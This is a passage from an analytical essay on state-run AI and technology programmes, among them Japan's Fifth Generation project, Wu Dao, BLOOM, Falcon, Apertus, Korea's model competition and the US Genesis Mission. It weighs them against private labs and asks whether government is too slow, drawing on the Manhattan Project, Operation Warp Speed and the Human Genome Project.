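ICOT committed to one theory of intelligence. Its *Aim of the Project* described logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing, and the institute chose logic programming as the method. A logic programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove the answer from them. For example, if the programmer enters that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent without being given the steps.

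A workstation of the early 1980s could make about 100,000 such inferences a second. ICOT wanted between 100 million and a billion, so it designed computers in which many processors worked on a proof at once. It produced five models of this "parallel inference machine", and according to the IPSJ Computer Museum the largest had 512 processors.

The parallel hardware did not suit the original programming method. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and backtracks to try another if the first fails. Coordinating this backtracking across hundreds of processors is hard, so ICOT wrote a new language, KL1, in which the computer commits to a rule as soon as its opening conditions hold. KL1 ran well in parallel, but it did not search for a proof automatically, as Prolog does. Programmers had to write the search themselves, and avoiding that work had been much of the appeal of logic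 programming.

Meanwhile ordinary computers caught up. From the mid-1980s general-purpose processors became roughly 50% faster each year. At that rate, a special machine that starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one loses its whole lead in under six years, because

1.5^5.7 ≈ 10

ICOT took years to design each generation of hardware, and by the time it finished, customers could often buy a faster workstation from Sun Microsystems or a cheap machine with an Intel chip. Sun and Intel sold to a much broader market, so they could spread the cost of each new design over far more machines.

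The project ended in 1992 with no product that Japan's computer industry wanted. The New York Times reported that June that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners, in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper said the industry lacked interest because it had changed direction while the project kept to a path that had looked sensible in 1982. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a follow-on project moved KL1 onto ordinary Unix computers, and ICOT closed in March 1995.

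Specialists rated the research more highly than the industry did. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, or perhaps thousands by the New York Times' count, which must include people well beyond ICOT's staff. These achievements did little to bring a reasoning machine closer, because people still had to write all of the machine's knowledge into it.

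Japan's Fifth Generation project failed, but it spent far less than private industry. In 1991, its most expensive year, it spent about ¥7 billion, while Japan's electronics and communications companies had spent about ¥2,150 billion on research the year before. American start-ups that built special AI computers failed for the same reason as ICOT, the institute that ran the project. But a start-up's investors could take their losses and leave while other firms tried something else, whereas Japan had put its main public effort into one design for a decade.

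### Wu Dao 2.0

The next state-backed system to look like a world leader was Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced in June 2021. BAAI is a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. Wu Dao 2.0 could write text in Chinese and English and produce images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known private model.

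Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks, of which only a few work on any one piece of text. GPT-3 used all its parameters every time, so the tenfold lead in parameters did not mean a tenfold lead in computation or ability. Google had described a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters some months earlier. BAAI claimed record results on nine benchmarks, but it did not release the full model, so outsiders could not check how it compared with GPT-3 in ordinary use. BAAI also did not publish the model's cost.

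In 2023 BAAI released Wu Dao 3.0, a family of open models much smaller than its predecessor. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build competitors. Some of the people behind Wu Dao were working at those companies. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, had co-founded Zhipu AI, and Yang Zhilin, who had contributed to Wu Dao, founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

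### BLOOM, Falcon and Apertus

Three later public projects published enough detail for a fair comparison with private models.

BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that the company Hugging Face coordinated. The French state provided computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The team trained the 176-billion-parameter model there on 384 Nvidia chips for nearly four months, finishing in July 2022. BLOOM could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it. It was about the size of GPT-3 but arrived two years later. In a broad comparison that Stanford University published in autumn 2022, it scored well below OpenAI's best model. BigScience was always a temporary project, and no larger version of BLOOM followed.

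Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Hugging Face judged it the best openly available model of its kind and placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test. It came closer to the best private models than any other state-funded model described here. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, so even this state project ran on a private company's computers. Training took about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The institute later turned to small models that run on modest hardware, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion parameters.

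Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps machine supplied up to 4,096 chips. They released it in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5. They published the model, the training method and the means to reconstruct the training data. The data covers more than 1,000 languages and excludes text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if they objected after the text was collected. In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, roughly matched a similar model that Meta had released a year earlier, but it was weaker in mathematics and programming.

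The earlier rule of thumb for training compute shows how far behind the public projects were. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, because OpenAI and xAI did not publish the details.

| Public model | Training compute (FLOP) | Large private model of the time | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 6 |
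| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 5 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 80 |

Until 2023, a rich state could get within a factor of about five of the leading private companies in computing power. By 2025, Switzerland was behind by a factor of about 80, despite having one of the world's best public supercomputers. Public machines have many users, and no science ministry replaces them as often as the companies expand their data centres.

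Compute is only part of the explanation, however. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of what Apertus used, and V3 was close to the best American models of the time on many tests. V3 was a mixture of experts that used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it could store a great deal without much computation. The FLOP figure also excludes the many experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand. The Swiss team had different aims, and its choice of data and languages probably lowered Apertus's scores on the usual English tests. Even so, buying more chips would not have given a state everything DeepSeek had.

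### South Korea's competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five company-led teams to compete to build Korean foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt to many tasks. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The programme had a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million) for chips, data and staff. A team could start with about 500 advanced chips and get around 1,000 if it did well. The ministry planned to judge the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

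This is close to a DARPA-style programme, and in the first round the ministry was willing to stop a team's funding. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI for its low overall score. It also dropped Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, because it wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch and Naver's contained an image-processing component that Alibaba had trained. LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, came first. In February the ministry gave one of the empty places to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

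LG reported that K-EXAONE ranked seventh among openly downloadable models on Artificial Analysis' index. That is a strong result after a few months of public support, but most of the credit belongs to LG's earlier work on language models, which began in 2021. The programme's target also limits what it can show about the race to strong AI, because teams had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models and could succeed without being first.

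The independence rule may slow the teams down. Using Alibaba's component was a reasonable shortcut if Naver wanted the best possible system as soon as possible. The ministry had a reason to forbid it, since a country that relies on foreign parts may lose access to them, but guarding against that is a different goal from building quickly.

### China's state laboratories and its companies

Companies have overtaken state-backed AI laboratories in China, the country often cited by people who expect a strong state to lead in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It founded or backed several large laboratories, including BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These laboratories had money, access to public supercomputers and a head start of several years, but they did not produce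 China's best models, which suggests that state direction was not the main advantage.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 appeared. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, built the Qwen models, and developers around the world have adapted the open ones. Moonshot, in which Alibaba has invested, released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, and it was among the best open models in the world at the time.

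No state laboratory produced a general model with comparable influence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work that did well on chemistry and materials problems. The laboratory built the model's language component by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on five trillion more tokens, about half of them scientific. Peng Cheng Laboratory worked with companies from the start, training one large model with Huawei in 2021 and another with Baidu.

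A supporter of state direction can fairly reply that public laboratories have other duties, such as basic research and work on Chinese-made chips, and that outsiders cannot see what China's military laboratories have built. Both points weaken the public record as evidence of what the Chinese state could do if it gave a single laboratory everything it needed, but neither is a reason to think that the state is ahead.

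The Chinese state did supply much of what the companies needed, and education may be the most important part. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who had signed DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Public universities had trained nearly all of these people. Several cities also give AI companies vouchers towards renting computers, and the government has planned a network of data centres in western provinces, where power is cheaper. City funds have invested in Zhipu, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, a public university. Zhipu is the hardest of these companies to classify as a government or private effort, because a state university developed its early methods and state investors paid for some of its growth, but the company chose its own products.

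The state could not supply enough good chips. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Official pressure to use Chinese chips may even have slowed the company down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. If Huawei's chips eventually become good enough, the early support for them will look wiser, but in 2025 it slowed the company that had done most to close the gap.

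It is not clear that the Chinese state puts in more money than private companies, either. In early 2025 it set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI investment fund. Within weeks, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, more than six times as much, on its own cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

### Wuhan's different path

Chinese officials have backed another path to general AI besides language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this effort in Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people. Researchers there, including staff of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University, work with Huawei and the city government to put AI into factories, shops, transport and public administration.

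This approach rests on embodiment, the view that an intelligent system must learn by acting in the world and seeing what happens, as a child does, and cannot learn enough from text. A language model can learn from text that wet floors are slippery, but an embodied system controlling a delivery robot would find out how much to slow down on a particular floor and get new evidence with every trip. In Wuhan, the "body" is partly the city itself. The system's developers want AI to learn from the data of a whole working society, and they have planned a large social simulator to model how people and institutions behave. Hannas and colleagues expect the system to help the state supervise citizens as well as support economic growth.

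Such a programme would suit a state better than a company, because a city government can open its hospitals, roads and offices to one experiment, while a company would have to negotiate with every owner. The programme would also back an idea that the main private investors have partly neglected, as ARPA-E did in energy. If language models reach a limit short of strong AI, Wuhan could have years of useful experience when others begin.

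The CSET report gives much better evidence of Wuhan's intentions than of its results. It draws largely on Chinese documents, which show who is taking part and what they hope to achieve, and local officials have good reasons to describe an ordinary automation project as a step towards general AI. The report contains no test in which a system from Wuhan outperforms the leading language models across a range of cognitive tasks. Learning in the real world is also slow. A language model can practise a programming problem thousands of times in an hour, while a system learning from a city's traffic sees only one morning rush a day. A simulator would help only as far as it behaves like the real city. Private companies are also working on embodied AI, training robots and models that predict physical events.

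### The Genesis Mission

The largest US government AI programme outside the Defense Department began on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has led some people to think the United States has started a government project to build strong AI.

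The order instead directs the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to build a shared platform that gives scientists access to supercomputers, government data, AI models and automated laboratories. Scientists will use it on problems such as fusion energy, new materials and drug discovery, and the department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The platform is also meant to include foundation models for particular sciences. A system that perfectly predicted how materials behave would be a great success for Genesis, but it would not be strong AI if it couldn't also do unrelated work such as bookkeeping.

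In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects from about 5,000 applications. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profit organisations. Most are small first-phase projects that last nine months and receive between $500,000 and $750,000. Successful teams can compete for a second phase worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects perhaps one in ten to get there, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The same article reports that some scientists worry nine months is too short for basic research and will reward teams that can show results quickly.

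In October the Department of Energy added twelve second-phase projects worth $159 million and six more small ones. By then it had begun to call the work "Super Intelligence for science", though the aim had not changed. The projects listed in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and software for running particle accelerators.

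#### How much money the mission has

The order itself provided no money and made most of the work depend on what Congress would approve. Since then officials have announced several sums that are easy to confuse:

| Sum | Announced | Who provides it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $320 million | December 2025 | Department of Energy | Starting the platform, its cloud and its model-building groups |
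| $293 million | March 2026 | Department of Energy | One call for research proposals, which led to the 278 projects |
| Over $5 billion | July 2026 | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding calls, data and facilities across government |
| Over $800 million | July 2026 | Outside partners | Support for the mission, partly in services such as cloud credits |

People most often confuse the $293 million and the $5 billion, perhaps because the $5 billion was announced on the same day as the list of projects. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, for example, describes the $5 billion as funding the 278 projects, which would average $18 million each. The department had allocated $250 million to them, as FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports, and $60 million of that was for a single nuclear energy project. The other 277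 therefore share about $190 million, an average of less than $700,000 each, which fits the stated size of a first-phase award.

Including the October awards, the department spent $434 million on 297 grants in the programme's first year, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which takes the figure from a science magazine. The $5 billion is much harder to interpret. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), officials promised contributions to problems from childhood cancer to nuclear weapons parts, but did not break down the total by agency or year, or separate new money from existing agency budgets.

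#### Who supplies the AI

Genesis buys access to its most capable general models from private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 companies that signed agreements with the department in December 2025. The government has also made buying easier for its own researchers. In a recorded video of the platform that the department showed at a conference in July 2026, a scientist picks a model, creates an access key and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through.

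The mission has its own model in development, but a company is building that too. Arcee AI (2026), a private American firm, announced Genesis-Science-1 with the department in July. Arcee will find the compute, prepare the data and train the model, while the national laboratories will supply scientific material, set realistic tasks and judge the results. One task might be to take over a half-finished simulation written in an old programming language, work out which earlier results to trust and decide what to run next. The division of labour is sensible because few companies have such material or the experts to mark the answers, but it leaves the department without a team that has trained a frontier model.

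The department plans to add more compute with Solstice, a machine announced in October 2025 that will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle will help build it at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would be very large for public science, but xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025, and Solstice will serve many research projects at once. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026).

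Genesis could still speed up the arrival of strong AI by helping the companies. One of its goals is to use AI to design more efficient chips and better ways of making them. If that work halved the energy needed for each operation, every AI company could do twice as much training with the same electricity. But chip factories take years to adopt a new material or process, so a discovery in 2027 might not reach data centres until the 2030s.

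Cuts elsewhere may offset some of the benefit. Liu reports that Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which has funded basic AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Congress decides the final figure, but if it agreed to the request, the foundation would lose almost as much in one year as all the agencies together have pledged to Genesis.

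## Is government too slow?

Most of the state programmes described so far finished behind private companies. A common explanation is that government is too slow to build anything that changes as quickly as AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Public bodies take longer than companies to budget, buy, hire and approve.
2. AI changes faster than public bodies can complete those steps.
3. The delays fall on the critical path, so they hold up the whole project.
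4. No government can exempt a programme from the delays for long.

Together, these claims imply that a government programme would lose to a company even from an equal start. The first two alone are not enough, because slow hiring doesn't delay the programme if the engineers would have to wait for a building anyway, and a president may be able to order everyone to skip the usual steps.

### Slow to regulate or slow to build

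Much of the evidence that government is slow concerns regulation. Technology can affect society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws, which lawyers call the pacing problem. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Arizona State University law professor Gary Marchant explains the problem using the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Some experts insisted around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it.

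Legislators have reason to hesitate because early on, nobody knows what a technology will do. But by the time its effects are clear, many people depend on it and changing it is expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the Collingridge dilemma, after the writer who described it in 1980. AI makes the dilemma worse because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major laws take years. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and those rules don't count that extra compute.

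Slow lawmaking does not show that a government would be slow to build AI. Legislators have to hear from the people a law would affect and settle their disagreements, whereas a builder needs only money, staff, equipment and permits. The United States used the atomic bomb in August 1945 but passed its first law on atomic energy a year later. It has funded nanotechnology research every year since 2001 without passing a law to govern the technology. The European Union, by contrast, adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, when no European public programme had trained a frontier model.

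### How long public projects take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has better evidence about how long government takes to build things. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's costliest weapon programmes. The major ones are now scheduled to take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The auditors think the average will rise, because several programmes have postponed important tests and reviews without changing their delivery dates.

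The Defense Department also has a fast track, on which programmes should complete a prototype or finish delivering new equipment within five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology when they joined. Of eight such programmes still on the track, seven need to develop their technology further. GAO advises the department to develop immature technology separately first. A programme to build strong AI could hardly follow that advice, since the immature technology would be the whole project.

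A month earlier GAO had described the incentives behind these delays. Officials try to award large contracts and commit their money quickly, because otherwise another programme may get it. They often measure success by how much they have spent. A failing project can then continue for years, which GAO calls "failing slow". DARPA's managers have the opposite incentive, because they can move money away from a failing team.

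Government procedures delay almost any federal project, although warships and missiles are a poor guide to how long a government takes to buy computers. An agency usually starts preparing its budget about a year and a half before the year in which it will spend the money. Congress often passes the budget late, and until it does, agencies generally cannot start new programmes. In 2023 the average federal agency took about 100 days to hire someone, against an official target of 80. From 2010 to 2018, federal agencies took four and a half years on average to complete a full environmental impact statement. Congress has since set a limit of two years, and many smaller projects need only a shorter review.

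### Pay and hiring

Pay limits are probably a bigger obstacle than slow hiring. In 2025 the highest salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional staff in the US government, was $195,200. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much, on top of salaries. A few researchers could ask for far more. According to the New York Times, Meta hired one 24-year-old for a package worth about $250 million over four years.

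The government can avoid the limits of its pay scale in some cases. DARPA can pay some technical staff more, and many national laboratories are outside the scale. Argonne National Laboratory's employees, for example, work for a company that manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy. When the government repays a contractor's costs, it normally covers each employee's pay only up to a limit, which was $646,000 in 2024. An agency can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills it needs.

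Pay limits would therefore affect some public routes much more than others. In a DARPA-style programme, the researchers stay at their universities and companies, so only the programme manager has to accept a government salary. A government laboratory would have to recruit the researchers itself. If the state nationalised a frontier company and applied the ordinary pay scale, many of the staff could leave for a competitor, and the state would lose much of what it had hoped to acquire.

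### Aurora and Colossus

The Department of Energy's Aurora supercomputer took almost ten years. In April 2015 the department announced $200 million for a machine that Intel would build at Argonne. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora*, it was to have a peak speed of 180 petaflops, or 180 million billion operations a second, and enter service in 2018.

Intel then dropped the line of processors it had planned to use. In 2017 the department began to rework the contract (Feldman, 2017, *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*). The new machine was to arrive in 2021 and exceed one exaflop, which is 1,000 petaflops. The contract's value rose to more than $500 million. Intel then fell behind on the manufacturing process for its new chips, and the date moved to 2023.

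Workers installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 computing units in June 2023. Engineers then spent a year and a half finding faults and preparing the machine for users. They finished acceptance testing in December 2024, and the machine opened to researchers in general the following month, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. Acceptance came nine years and eight months after the first award.

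xAI built Colossus in Memphis to train its Grok models. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the computer's 100,000 chips, says that the two companies built it and its supporting facility in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. These figures come from a press release, but nobody disputes that xAI moved unusually quickly.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between government and business. Aurora's time is counted from before Intel had finished designing the chips, while xAI used chips that NVIDIA was already mass-producing and put them in a vacant factory. Most of Aurora's delay came from Intel, a private company (Tom's Hardware, *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers*). The same department ordered another supercomputer, Frontier, in 2019, with chips from AMD. Frontier passed one exaflop three years later under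 similar federal rules, so those rules cannot account for all of Aurora's ten years.

Even so, the department's approach made Aurora vulnerable to Intel's problems. It had ordered a novel machine years in advance from one supplier, partly to advance American computer design. When Intel's chips were late, the project had to wait. xAI only wanted a large training computer soon, so it bought what was already on the market.

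xAI also took risks with regulation that a federal laboratory could hardly take. It ran gas turbines at the site for months without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them, while residents complained about pollution. Part of the company's speed came from acting first and arguing afterwards.

### The newest public machines

The Department of Energy has since become much faster, at least with smaller machines. In October 2025 it agreed with AMD to build Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. AMD pays part of the cost and gets about half of the computing time, and the Genesis Mission gets the rest. Lux opened on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

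| Machine | Counting from | Until | Time taken | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | First award, April 2015 | Acceptance, December 2024 | 9 years 8 months | 63,744 |
| Lux | Agreement, October 2025 | Opening, November 2026 | About 13 months | Over 4,000 |
| Colossus, first stage | Start of building work, 2024 | Completion, 2024 | 122 days | 100,000 |

Thirteen months is far less than Aurora took, so a public laboratory doesn't need a decade if it buys existing chips and lets the seller invest. But AMD had first promised Lux for early 2026. By July it expected an October start (北村, 2026, *AMD、次世代スーパーコンピューターでGenesis Missionを推進*), and the machine opened in November. Lux also has only about 4% as many chips as the first stage of Colossus. Argonne's TARA, which also went into service in November, is smaller still, with 2,688 NVIDIA chips (DonanımHaber, *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen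 süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*).

Solstice, which will have 100,000 chips, is a fairer test of whether the department can build at a company's scale. The department announced it in October 2025, but Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that the announcement left unclear who would pay for it or where it would be built. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help it build a 100,000-chip centre, apparently for the same purpose. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that the laboratory expected to need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. Argonne was still looking for partners to build and pay for a centre of that size nine months after the Solstice announcement, more than twice as long as xAI took to build Colossus.

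These cases support the first premise for ordinary public projects, especially large ones. They support the second premise too, but a fast-moving technology mainly harms a programme that cannot change its plans. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to one design for ten years while ordinary computers caught up. Joshua Elliott's DARPA programme, by contrast, replaced years of work with a language model as soon as that became the better option. A slow budget does less harm if the people spending the money can still choose the newest chips and methods.

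### Which delays hold up the whole project

Whether a delay changes the finishing date depends on what else is happening at the time. Suppose Congress has provided the money for a national AI laboratory. One group takes 4 months to hire researchers, who take 24 months to develop a training method. Another group takes 24 months to get permits for a data centre and 12 months to build it. The main training run needs both the method and the building, so

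months until the training run = the larger of (4 + 24) and (24 + 12) = 36

If the laboratory could hire everyone overnight, it would still need 36 months to start the training run, because the researchers would finish early and wait for the building. If it got the permits in 6 months, the building would be ready after 18 months, but the method would still take 28 months. Cutting 18 months from the permits would bring the training run forward by only 8 months.

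Adding up every public delay overstates how late a programme will be. The most damaging delays are the ones that hold up everything else. A late budget is usually one of them, because a new programme cannot hire or build without money. Slow permits and chip deliveries matter when the state builds its own data centre. Hiring time matters less, unless pay limits keep away someone essential.

### The Manhattan Project

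The Manhattan Project, the best-known example of a fast government programme, began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The committee that Roosevelt set up started with $6,000 for research. The Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, three years after the letter. The first test explosion followed 34 months later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time.

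Groves had wartime powers. Within days of his appointment he had secured the highest priority for scarce materials and approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge, where some families had only weeks to leave. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. When copper for the electromagnets ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use in its place.

The project also saved time by accepting waste. Nobody knew the best way to produce material for a bomb, so Groves had contractors build plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. Work on one of the enrichment plants began before anyone had a satisfactory version of the filter it needed. The chemical company DuPont started building the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, in October 1943, and it was running 11 months later.

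This approach depended on knowing roughly what to build. By 1941 British physicists had calculated that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The estimate was rough, and in 1944 Los Alamos scientists had to abandon their first plutonium bomb design. But the estimate gave Groves a reason to build factories for bomb material before the weapon's design was finished. No theory predicts how much compute would be enough for strong AI, or whether present training methods could produce it at all. A state could build several huge data centres in parallel and find that all of them needed the same undiscovered idea to produce strong AI.

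The project also didn't have to hire scientists away from private companies building bombs. Los Alamos paid university physicists roughly their previous salaries, and many joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. To join a government project, AI researchers would have to leave companies in which they may own valuable shares. In the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, describes a workshop on the US government's role in advanced AI. Organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy invited six professional forecasters and five policy experts. Many of them doubted that a Cold War-style government project was feasible, because private companies already led the field and employed the specialists.

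### Operation Warp Speed

Laye would prefer to copy Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use about seven months later, on 11 and 18 December. Vaccines usually take years to develop. The government had committed roughly $18 billion to the programme by the end of 2020.

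Companies normally wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, so that a successful vaccine would be ready to ship. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money but no time. Officials also used emergency powers to put vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies. They signed many of the agreements under the same kind of flexible authority that DARPA uses.

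The operation's most ambitious target was 300 million doses by January 2021, but by the end of that month the two manufacturers had released only about 64 million. That was still far faster than usual.

Most of the inventing was done before Warp Speed began. Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020 and started testing it on people in March, using years of government-funded research on related viruses. Pfizer took no money from Warp Speed for development, although it signed a $1.95 billion advance order for its first 100 million doses. The operation sped up the testing and manufacture of promising designs, and the government was the only American buyer. Everyone also agreed to judge success by comparing infections among people given the vaccine with infections among people given a placebo.

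Laye writes that he is certain a programme like Warp Speed could, within one year, produce an AI that does ten years of machine-learning research in one year. Warp Speed doesn't justify that confidence. It would be a good model if researchers had several complete designs for strong AI and lacked only the chips to try them. If they still lack a design, guaranteed purchases could encourage more people to look for one, but nobody could promise when they would find it.

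### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project sped up without any wartime powers. It began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. By early 1998, halfway through, its laboratories had read only a few per cent. They had spent much of the time mapping the genome and improving their methods.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the parent company of Applied Biosystems, a maker of sequencing machines, announced a private company that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. It was soon named Celera. The public laboratories divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew and read one piece at a time. Celera planned to break the whole genome into millions of small fragments, read them all and have computers fit them together. The public method was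 more careful, but mapping the pieces took time.

The public project responded within months. Britain's Wellcome Trust, a charity and one of the project's main funders, promised its laboratory much more money within days. In the autumn the American leaders moved the final deadline from 2005 to 2003 and planned a rough draft for 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft forward to the spring of 2000. Both sides announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

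Competition probably caused much of the speed-up, since the public deadlines moved so soon after Celera's announcement. New sequencing machines, which Applied Biosystems sold to both sides, made the earlier dates possible. The public laboratories already had money and trained staff. Much of their delay had come from the order in which they chose to do the work, so they could deliver a useful draft early by postponing the slow work of filling gaps.

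Celera's speed is also hard to judge. It collected its own data in about nine months, far faster than the public project had worked before 1998. But the public laboratories posted their results online every day, and Celera included them in its draft. In 2002 leaders of the public project argued that Celera's method had relied on those results to put the fragments in order, which Celera's scientists denied. Because Celera started eight years after the public project and used its data, Celera's speed is not good evidence of who would win from an equal start.

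A public AI programme could benefit from competition in the same way, but it would lack some advantages that helped the genome project speed up suddenly. The genome had a known length, so everyone could see how much was left. Laboratories in several countries could each read a different section, whereas the chips in one large training run must exchange results constantly. By 1998 the public side had already spent eight years preparing, while a new government programme would face companies that had been preparing for longer than it had.

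### Falcon 9

Falcon 9, a rocket made by the private company SpaceX, suggests that government methods can make the same engineering far more expensive. It first flew in June 2010, less than five years after SpaceX announced it. The company said it had spent about $300 million developing the rocket, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, some of whose technology Falcon 9 reused. NASA checked these figures and in 2011 published an estimate of what the development would have cost under its own traditional approach. It estimated about $4 billion, roughly ten times SpaceX's combined figure, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach.

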